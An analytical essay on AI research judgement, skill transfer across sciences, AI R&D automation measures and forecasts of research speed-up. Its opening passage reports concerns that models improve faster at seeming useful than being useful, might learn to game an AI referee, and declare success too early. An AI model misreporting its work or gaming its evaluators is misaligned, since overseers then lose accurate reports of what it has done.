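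These are one person's impressions, and Greenblatt says that his unusually long and difficult projects make the problems more common. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, read their agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with attractive claims and withdrew them when the evidence went against them. Several things could explain the difference, such as the newer model Kirgis and colleagues used and their instruction that the reviewing agent behave like a qualified referee. Their papers still presented weak negative results as real findings, which is closer to poor judgement than to deceit.

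Greenblatt's account raises a problem for measuring judgement with an AI judge, which Anthropic used for both the next-step test and the session success rates. A constant bias would have little effect on a trend, but Greenblatt thinks models are improving faster at seeming useful than at being useful, especially on hard-to-check work. If he is right, the bias grows with each model, and rising scores could exaggerate the improvement. The risk is smaller where results leave hard evidence, such as jobs that stop crashing, than where the judge has to assess an untested proposal.

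It also weakens the hope of training research taste with AI reviewers. A model trained against the referee in the NeurIPS experiment might learn to design better experiments, or just to write papers the referee found harder to fault. Without a real result to check against, the company couldn't easily tell which had happened.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these particular faults would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard relative to the models' ability as his were, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts themselves disagree. Although he expects broad competence, his forecast implies that judgement will improve unevenly, with the most contested research questions last.

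### How much of the companies' research AI leads

AI companies have also begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. Their scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than 60 tasks in six phases (deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) and rates each task from 0 to 5. The title refers to O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up American jobs. Epoch AI wanted a full list because forecasters tend to extend the trends that are easiest to measure, which can miss most of a researcher's job.

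| Level | Role of AI | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Do everything |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up | Work as they did before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a broad request | Supervise, correct and approve |
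| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or no part |

In September 2026, Anthropic used this scale for its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic concluded from internal records, including Slack messages, that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but people still made the main decisions in about three-quarters of it. No part that Anthropic measured had reached level 5, at which a system would find a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people.

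Some of the speed of that rise may come from the scale itself. A task counts towards the 26% only when it moves from level 3 to level 4, so many tasks could improve gradually for a year and then reach level 4 within a few months, much as the debate program went from failure to success. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI.

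The index is also a poor measure of judgement, because level 4 begins with a request from a person. If an engineer asks Claude to make a data pipeline faster and approves the result, Claude has led the task, but the engineer decided that the pipeline was worth improving. Level 4 would be strong evidence of judgement for a task in the deciding phase, such as whether to use a new post-training recipe at full scale. But a total of 26% could come almost entirely from building and running things, and a company could raise it much further without giving AI any say in what to study.

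OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows where the company's researchers use AI by sorting the text its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's phases. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. Every kind of work had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up very little of the text.

Planning would produce little text even if agents did all of it, because a program can take thousands of lines while a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence. Its small share of text therefore doesn't prove that agents plan badly. Researchers may also prefer to keep these decisions. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. That division of labour fits a savant profile, but it also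 fits a broadly capable system that users don't yet trust.

OpenAI has better evidence on execution. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. It warned that researchers' computing power had grown too. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the definition does not include choosing the tasks.

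OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at researchers' requests, grouped by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several groups. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Many of these tasks would presumably be failures under Anthropic's rule, which counts a session as a success only if nobody has to correct the agent. So the two companies' success rates are not comparable, and a rise in either may reflect a different mix of better work and less supervision.

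The classifier also left out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. This is sensible for measuring success, but it removes much of the work Greenblatt and Patel disagree about. If agents were getting better at fixing infrastructure but making no progress on vague research questions, OpenAI's chart could still show a steady rise.

METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October, which gave them a closer view than either company's public figures allow. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found human researchers still in control, with most of the benefit coming from AI as an assistant. They also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of their conclusions. One conclusion, as he summarised it in a statement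 that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR worked with unreleased models stronger than those in the NeurIPS experiment, so its finding suggests that the gap in judgement had narrowed less by October than the rise in the index might imply. Outsiders can't examine the reasons because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Even the people who saw it could interpret much of it in several plausible ways, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

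## Other sciences and unfamiliar work

AI companies try especially hard to make their models good at AI research, which is one reason Greenblatt expects AI R&D to be among the models' best fields. Companies put less effort into most other sciences, and many of those sciences depend on laboratories, patients or instruments that produce results slowly. Models' performance in those fields helps to show how well their abilities transfer beyond the kinds of work companies have built training tasks for. This evidence is imperfect because companies also train models heavily on mathematics and disclose little about the rest of their training.

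### What scientists use Claude for

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), published in November, examined 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. About 129,000 took place in Claude's general chat and office tools, and 78,000 in Claude Code, its programming tool. All came from consumer plans, so the sample leaves out researchers whose employers buy access for them. One language model decided whether a session was scientific research, and another assigned it a field, a subfield and a task from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks that estimates how much time researchers spend on each. To protect privacy, Anthropic kept only these labels.

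*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026), a summary for Korean software developers, describes how Anthropic checked the labels. On 5,000 invented transcripts with known labels, the classifier identified the field correctly 83% of the time and the exact task 69% of the time. Half the transcripts still contained wording from the correct label, and task accuracy fell to 64% when those were excluded. Results for broad fields and kinds of work are therefore more reliable than results for single tasks.

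Fields with more researchers generally had more sessions, but computer scientists, mathematicians, statisticians and social scientists used Claude more than expected for their numbers, while chemists and medical researchers used it less. Researchers in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but accounted for 5.0% of the Claude sessions and 15.2% of the Claude Code sessions.

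Anthropic also compared the sessions with the way researchers divide their research time, leaving out teaching and other duties.

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

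Scientists used Claude least for the work they considered most important. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, ranked ideas first and data gathering second in importance to their results.

The study then compared use with a language model's ratings of how well AI should be able to do each task. Compared with their share of research time, tasks in the top fifth of these ratings had about twice the share of Claude use and four times the share of Claude Code use. Scientists hardly used Claude for the bottom fifth, which contains most physical tasks. Wei's law would predict this pattern, but the ratings are only estimates, and nobody tested Claude on the tasks. Language models also produced the session labels, so the same errors about what AI is good at could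 affect both the ratings and the labels.

How often people use Claude for a task is also a poor measure of how well it does that task. A session counts whether or not Claude succeeded, so a task that takes five attempts can look more popular than one it completes at once. People may hand over tedious work that is quick to check and keep the work they enjoy. Anthropic suggests that some scientists prefer to develop their own ideas, and that others ask for ideas during sessions that the classifier labelled as something else. In a separate sample from Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, nearly twice the share on ordinary Claude. Much of that difference probably comes from who uses the product and what it prompts them to do.

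In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used the company's AI, and found a different mix. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. When exploring a new direction, scientists often asked the AI what to investigate, but they usually supplied the specific research question themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. On average, they asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests. Within the same kind of task, they did this more often when the request needed more expertise. The follow-up rate is slightly closer to a measure of ability, although an expert may also follow up because an answer is interesting.

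### Mathematics

Finding a proof can take years, but a computer can quickly check one formalised in a language such as Lean. Greenblatt and Patel would therefore both expect AI's strongest results outside software to be in mathematics, and its results there are very strong.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of 43 problems (97.6%) and later solved the last one, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets of problems because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors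 can't account for most of the rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

Every FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author already knows. The problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős come closer to research, because many are still listed as open on a website where Thomas Bloom collects more than a thousand of them. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the problems. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he didn't know about, which is useful but takes a different skill from proving something new. Models have since contributed new proofs for some of the problems. Solving them still doesn't test whether a model can choose a question worth asking, since people had already chosen the questions.

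In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had claimed in September that the same model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). The manuscripts include a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one family of geometric objects, CM abelian varieties, and a result on where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, cannot equal zero.

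The Hodge result proves a special case of a decades-old conjecture. The zeta result adds to a long line of theorems on the same question. The Navier–Stokes claim concerns a problem with a precise official statement. None of the three is a new theory in Patel's sense, although some of the 722 manuscripts may contain ideas that later develop into one. Readers can't calculate a success rate from the count unless OpenAI says how many problems the model attempted.

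These results still weaken the sceptical claim that models can only assemble routine steps, because such models should have stalled on conjectures that specialists had failed to settle for decades. But they provide little evidence about whether a model would have thought to ask those questions, which is the part of mathematics most like choosing a research direction.

### Calculation and taste in physics

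Results in theoretical physics divide in much the same way. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a challenge von Hippel set AI companies in his former field, a "nine-loop" calculation in a simplified theory of particles that physicists use to develop their methods. Each loop adds a finer correction to the prediction of how particles scatter and enormously increases the work. Claude completed the calculation about a month later. Von Hippel had chosen a problem that physicists knew how to solve in principle but that seemed to need too much computation, because he couldn't judge in advance how hard a new idea would be to find.

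According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz looked for problems that suited Claude's strengths, such as mathematics and reading papers quickly, and built a toolkit for exact calculations. The toolkit computed 30 difficult integrals from particle physics, 15 of which nobody had calculated before. Because the same equations appear in many subjects, he then applied it to other fields. He reports 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months, on subjects from forest ecology to word stress in 6,072 languages.

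A narrow specialist would not manage that range. But Schwartz found that Claude's results were often technically correct and scientifically unremarkable. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model. Schwartz also says Claude declares success too early and can't be trusted to judge what is interesting. He admits that in unfamiliar fields he tends to agree with whatever it claims, which is a reason for caution about the manuscripts that no specialist has examined.

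Schwartz chose the problems to suit Claude, so the 36 manuscripts show where its execution transfers easily but don't measure how often it would do well on problems that researchers in a field chose themselves. They also suggest that skill at calculation transfers to new subjects sooner than taste does, which agrees with Greenblatt's remark in April that taste carried over poorly between domains.

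### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models passed specialists some time ago on biological tasks that produce only text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of open-ended biology questions on which people with relevant doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best model beat that baseline by about 60%, which would put its score near 61%. Models were also up to 90% better than experts at suggesting what had gone wrong in a laboratory experiment.

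AISI also found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, from 2.8 to 7.9, leaves little doubt that the models helped.

Results were much less impressive in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet without them. Over the summer of 2025, they attempted a series of laboratory tasks that made up one workflow. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed it, about four people and five people respectively.

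With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a modest difference in completion. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though that difference could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

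The trial measured the performance of a person and a model together, so the contrast between protocols and practice doesn't mean the models lacked biological knowledge. A novice has to notice that a sample looks wrong, describe it accurately, and carry out the advice with unpractised hands, and the model has only the novice's description to work from. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

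The newer evidence comes from individual projects led by experts. Anthropic described one in November 2026, in which a team was studying hollow protein particles. Thomas reports in *Des chercheurs ont utilisé Claude pour cartographier une structure cellulaire en 3D* that the researchers made fifteen candidate proteins and that microscopy confirmed the expected shape in four. Claude then installed the image-processing software and ran it under the researchers' direction. It produced a first complete model of one particle after 34 hours, and the final maps took about a week. But the team lost two weeks to a laboratory protocol that Claude proposed, and a missed processing step produced a map mixed with its own mirror image.

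Both errors fit the difference in feedback. The researchers discovered the bad protocol only after spending time at the bench, whereas software can rerun a failed image-processing step as soon as somebody notices the problem. The mirror image is still a useful warning, because the software reported no error and a person who knew what to look for had to check the result. Life scientists who tried Claude Science similarly told The Scientist that the tool occasionally made mistakes, so they had to check its work carefully.

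### Programming a robot dog

Robotics may be the hardest case for a model trained mostly on text and code. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees who weren't robotics experts to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, and let only one team use Claude Opus 4.1. Without human help, Opus 4.1 got stuck connecting to the robot and couldn't do the tasks.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, including connecting to the robot's sensors, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181 minutes. Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, partly because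 it quickly chose a workable way to connect to the sensors, while the people had tried several.

Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve robotics and that the gains came from more general scaling. If so, this is a good example of transfer from software to a field the company had not targeted, although the transferred skill was mostly software too. Connecting a camera and detecting a ball in its images are programming jobs with quick, clear results. The comparison teams were also beginners.

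Opus 4.7 failed at the part that most involved the physical world, which was returning the ball to its starting point. It could write a program that moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it in the right direction, but with poor control. The volunteers' programs had failed too, although volunteers using a hand controller could nudge the ball back, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. Feedback was fast, since the ball visibly goes off course within a second or so. As on Anthropic's compiler task, fast feedback was not enough, perhaps because the task needs perception and control that the model has practised little. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably manage it with more time and better supporting software.

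### Time horizons in different fields

In its 2025 analysis *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR compared fields in the same unit by estimating time horizons from existing benchmarks, based on how long people would need for each question or task. In software and reasoning, including competition mathematics, the best models at the time had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. For using a computer through its screen, as a person would, the horizon was some 40 to 100 times shorter.

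The horizons in most of these fields were nevertheless growing at similar rates. Tesla's driving software was an exception, with a horizon that doubled only about once every 20 months. If the horizons in two fields both double every four months and one is 40 times longer, the shorter one needs about 21 months to reach the longer one's present level, and by then the longer one has also grown 40-fold. This history therefore partly supports both sides, since ability improved broadly but remained just as uneven.

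AISI found similar growth in its own tests. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take an expert an hour, and by mid-2025 they succeeded over 40% of the time. The length of the cybersecurity tasks they could complete doubled about every eight months, which AISI considered an upper limit on the doubling time. These numbers are now mostly out of date. In May 2026, METR reported that its existing tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models, and no one has published an equally broad comparison of fields for the models released since.

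### Learning on the job

All these results concern tasks that somebody could set out in advance. Many jobs depend on things a newcomer has to learn on the job, and Patel suspects this will stop AI systems from becoming generally competent. The brilliant graduate in his example, who suddenly has to negotiate with Iran, lacks knowledge that intelligence doesn't supply. He says even the very smart people he knows are not that effective in fields they don't understand.

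In the Dwarkesh interview, Greenblatt replied that somebody good at picking up new fields would handle the negotiation pretty well if they had time to train, talk to people and practise. He regards most fields as "fundamentally pretty shallow", so a clever generalist with a few core skills can get going quickly. He expects an AI system to pick up a new job through something like a larger version of in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its current conversation without any change to its parameters.

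Greenblatt estimates that a model learns as much about a code base in an hour as a person does in a few weeks. The model starts many copies of itself, each copy reads part of the code and reports back, and the model then looks more closely at a few places. People can't divide their attention this way, so the advantage should carry over to any field with a lot to read. Greenblatt also expects quick improvement, because a company can give models the task of adding a complicated feature to a large code base and check the result.

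However, code bases are a favourable example because nearly everything a newcomer needs is in the files, the files don't change while the model reads them, and a test shows whether it understood them. A negotiator has to work out what the other side wants when the other side has reasons to hide it, and one bad guess may end the talks. Reading faster helps with the background but doesn't reveal what the other side is hiding. Patel's other examples, persuading a president and making Google more profitable within a quarter, have the same difficulty.

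In Greenblatt's example, the model's understanding also stops deepening after about an hour, which matters for long jobs. In AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, an undated summary of expert interviews, some experts thought that AI could not automate most mental work without continual learning, meaning that a model keeps improving from experience after its release. AISI noted that current systems arguably have no natural way to do this. Most of the interviewees believed that scaling up language models would be enough to automate most mental work, so the doubt didn't come only from people who already rejected that approach. They also named a lack of original insight as a major weakness, though the mathematical results of 2026 have made that harder to say without qualification.

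Schwartz's manuscripts are perhaps the closest we have to evidence from real work. In ecology, Claude had access to a huge literature and could do the calculations, but it still produced a finding that an ecologist thought would bore other ecologists. Newcomers to a field usually learn what its members find interesting by talking to them over months. One conversation with an expert improved Claude's work considerably, so Greenblatt could reply that Claude mainly lacked access to colleagues. We can't tell from this example whether Claude would have done better on the next ecological question without asking again.

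### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests one part of this ability directly. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, released it in March 2026 as a collection of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player sees a grid, chooses an action, sees what changes, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. Under the rules in the foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, a model earns credit for each level according to how efficiently it finishes:

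level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model takes. Credit for using fewer actions than the baseline is capped. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline to finish a level gets 25%, so blind trial and error lowers the score even when it eventually works.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.50%, by the ARC Prize Foundation's later calculation. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day in September. A harness is another name for a scaffold, and here it also controls what the model can remember.

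The two tests differ in how they manage the model's memory. A game can last for hundreds of moves, and the model's reasoning about each move adds text until there is too much to fit in its context, the text it has in view at any moment. The system then has to select what to keep. To finish the fifth level, the model may need something it discovered in the first, such as what a certain colour does. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model, while the Provider Adapter harness also lets Astra use features that OpenAI designed for managing its context. The games and the model are the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference comes from the surrounding system.

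The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which makes it the right one for comparing Astra with Opus 5. But quite different kinds of performance can produce that score. A model could get 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on fewer than two-thirds of the levels and failing the rest. The 99.9% figure is a better guide to what someone could achieve with OpenAI's complete system. People also manage their own memories while they play, so it is fair to let a model do so. But OpenAI may have developed those features with similar games in mind, and we can't tell from the comparison how much they would help in a different kind of work.

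Astra's results count strongly against the claim that models can act sensibly only in situations they have practised. The test games are new to the model, and even on the Standard harness its score would have seemed out of reach six months earlier. Defenders of the claim can reply that companies can build thousands of small games with hidden rules and train on them, which would make ARC-AGI-3 a familiar kind of task with unfamiliar details. But anyone who gives this reply accepts much of what Greenblatt needs, because he proposes to use just this kind of varied practice to teach systems to learn on the job.

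How far the skill extends beyond games is a harder question. In ARC-AGI-3, every action has a visible effect, the rules stay fixed, and a player can learn everything it needs in one sitting. A factory engineer may wait weeks to learn whether a change worked, while other conditions change too. The gap between the harnesses also suggests that a system may discover a rule and then lose it, which would do much more damage over a year in a job than over an afternoon of play.

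Greenblatt's own forecasts also allow a role for practice. When Patel asked about the people who edit his podcast's videos, Greenblatt guessed that AI would automate their job at about the same time as AI R&D, but said that this was very sensitive to how much companies focused on teaching models to understand video. A system that could learn any job after starting it would depend much less on what its developers chose to teach it.

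## What each view implies for the speed of AI progress

A system that writes kernels 50 times as fast as an expert speeds up AI research by a smaller factor, because researchers also do a lot of other work. The overall gain depends on how much of the work the system speeds up, and on whether doing more of that work can make up for doing less of the rest. Forecasters who agree on how fast a system writes kernels can therefore disagree by years about when AI progress will accelerate.

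### A savant and a generalist compared

Amdahl's law gives the gain when every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. If work of kind i takes a share sᵢ of the time and a system makes it aᵢ times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s₁/a₁ + s₂/a₂ + … + sₙ/aₙ)

The example below applies the law to the three profiles. All the shares and speed-ups are invented.

| Work | Share of research time | Savant | Broad with peaks | Uniform |
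|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 50× | 50× | 3× |
| Running experiments | 30% | 1× | 5× | 3× |
| Choosing experiments | 25% | 1× | 2× | 3× |
| Decisions on large runs | 15% | 1× | 1.5× | 3× |
| Overall | 100% | 1.4× | 3.4× | 3× |

With the savant, a project that used to take 100 days still needs 70 days of other work plus 0.6 days of coding. Even instant coding would only raise the speed-up to 1.43×. With the broad system, the project takes 0.6 + 6 + 12.5 + 10 = 29.1 days, and more than three-quarters of that time goes to choosing experiments and making decisions on large runs. Making its coding ten times faster again would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.4× to 3.5×, but doubling its speed at decisions on large runs would raise it to 4.1×.

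The example may understate the savant's effect, since running experiments also gives fairly quick feedback. If the savant also ran experiments 50 times as fast, the overall speed-up would be 2.4×. But it could not exceed 2.5× while people did the other 40% of the work at their old pace.

### When cheap work replaces scarce work

Amdahl's law does not account for researchers changing how they work. If coding took almost no time, they might run ten hastily chosen experiments instead of one good one. In an April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt described doing something similar in his safety projects. He often made up for a model's poor taste by having it do the project much more thoroughly, which meant more low-value work. He also believed much current AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with unremarkable taste would speed it up a lot.

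Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers divide their time in the best way, the overall speed-up becomes:

overall speed-up = (s₁a₁^(σ−1) + … + sₙaₙ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, it becomes the product of the speed-ups, each raised to the power of its share. The same invented figures give these results.

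| Ease of substitution | Savant | Broad with peaks | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 (none) | 1.4× | 3.4× | 3× |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8× | 4.4× | 3× |
| σ = 1 | 3.2× | 6.6× | 3× |

At σ = 1, the savant speeds up research slightly more than the uniform system does. If coding could replace all other research work, researchers would only code, and the savant would speed them up 50×. Greenblatt considered an extreme case in which AI did easily checked software tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, with no other improvement. He thought AI research would still accelerate massively, probably by a route very different from today's. So someone who expects savants can also expect fast progress if they think cheap work substitutes well for judgment.

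Lambert expects poor substitution. In his March essay for Interconnects, he wrote that adding agents and computing power to a problem produces more loss and repetition, and he expected progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. This suggests that σ may fall as the amount of cheap work grows. For example, a team may learn something from its first ten extra experiments and then only repeat it in the next thousand.

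### Experiments need chips

Researchers also wait for computers, and a faster researcher doesn't make a training run finish sooner. If 20 of the example's 30 days of running experiments are spent waiting for chips, the savant's speed-up stays at 1.4×, but the broad system's falls from 3.4× to 2.2× and the uniform system's from 3× to 2.1×. No system could exceed 5× without shortening the wait.

Limited computing power also weakens the case for substitution, because many mediocre experiments use up chips that good ones need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier tried to measure how easily labour can replace experimental computing power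 in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

Better judgment could reduce the delay caused by the shortage. If the broad system chose experiments well enough to halve the wait, its speed-up would rise from 2.2× to 2.8×. Greenblatt wrote in April that AI systems able to get more out of expensive resources than top experts would speed up research massively, and might even fully automate it. He said this would amount to matching the best people's research taste, which seemed at least several years away at the current rate of improvement.

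Computing power may also limit which discoveries are useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining algorithms improved by about 2.5× a year for the largest models but only 1.5× for small ones. If many improvements help only large models, an automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could accumulate ideas that it can't yet use. But researchers may have found these improvements because they were building ever larger models, and a laboratory short of chips might look for ones it could use.

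### What AI 2027 assumes about transfer

The *AI 2027* scenario divides the path to superintelligence into milestones, starting with AI systems matching the best human coders on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Its forecasters expected this to happen in 2026. For each later milestone, they estimated how long the work would take people without help from AI, and how much AI would speed up research once it reached that milestone. Newman collected their central estimates in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*.

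| Milestone | What the system can do | Time from the previous milestone at human speed | Speed-up of AI research at the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task that a company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply | 2.5 to 6 years | 5× |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The job of the best human researcher, faster and in many copies | 3.4 years | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 19 years | 250× |
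| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 95 years | 2,000× |

The first interval also includes recent growth in computing power, as Lifland pointed out to Newman, while the others exclude it. At 5 times human speed, 3.4 years of work would take eight months. The forecast is shorter than that because the speed-up grows along the way. Similarly, 19 years of work at 25 times human speed would take nine months.

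The gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher depends on how well coding skill transfers to research. The forecasters gave a 15% chance that there would be no gap, because whatever produced the coder might also produce the researcher with a little tinkering. That would require very strong transfer. Otherwise, they estimated that closing the gap would take about four years of human work, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years. In that case, developers would still have to work out how to train the judgment that coding practice didn't provide.

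The 5× speed-up for a superhuman coder also assumes a good deal of substitution. Under Amdahl's law, faster coding alone could make research 5 times as fast only if coding took up at least 80% of research time. By the scenario's definition, a company with a superhuman coder could run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the coding labour. If coding is 30% of research and σ = 1, this would make research 7.7 times as fast. The assumed 5× is closer to this figure than to the 1.4× that fixed shares give. If the coder turned out to be a savant and 1.4× was right, the 3.4 years of work would take about two and a half years of calendar time, not counting the extra work that poor transfer would create.

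The scenario relies on transfer again at the end. Its forecasters treated the step from AI research to all other cognitive tasks as about half as big as the step from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one, partly because they expected many research skills to carry over to other fields.

### The bet against Amdahl's law

Newman objected that speed-ups of this size require AI to accelerate almost every detail of research. Under Amdahl's law, a 250× speed-up is possible only if less than 0.4% of the original work still runs at human speed, and a 2,000× speed-up only if less than 0.05% does. He called this "pricing to perfection" and noted that engineers often run into the law when they try to make a system just twice as fast.

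The forecasters had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI that was brilliant at choosing experiments but no better than people at carrying them out, when researchers spent half their time on each. If the AI chose experiments instantly, research would go twice as fast. Better choices could also reduce the number of experiments needed. If a third as many were enough, research would go six times as fast.

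Newman replied that strength at one part of research can't always make up for weakness at another. He also expected the skill of choosing good experiments to appear well after the skill of implementing them. The second point is stronger, because the forecasters' example depends on choosing experiments well, which a savant can't do. A brilliant coder with poor judgment would write more code for each experiment but wouldn't reduce the number of experiments.

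Greenblatt replied that Newman had read the superhuman researcher milestone too narrowly. That largely removes the problem by definition, because people no longer hold back any of the work if a system can do all of it. He also expected full automation to arrive everywhere at about the same time, apart from vision and physical tasks. Another commenter compared AI research with pure mathematics, where a billion fast copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians would presumably make progress more than a thousand times as fast. The commenter suggested that if AI research differs, it is because it needs computing power, which Newman had hardly discussed.

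Lifland said the milestone included everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve AI's research ability, but that data collection should probably be separate. Patel thinks much of the progress comes from collecting expert judgment. If Patel is right, a system could pass the milestone and still have to wait for data.

### Forecasts made in 2026

According to AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the AI 2027 scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. Lifland gave only a 20% chance that progress would be at least that fast.

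The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, now concentrates on an earlier milestone, the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reasons were faster growth in METR's time horizons and, for Kokotajlo, how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. Their medians for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

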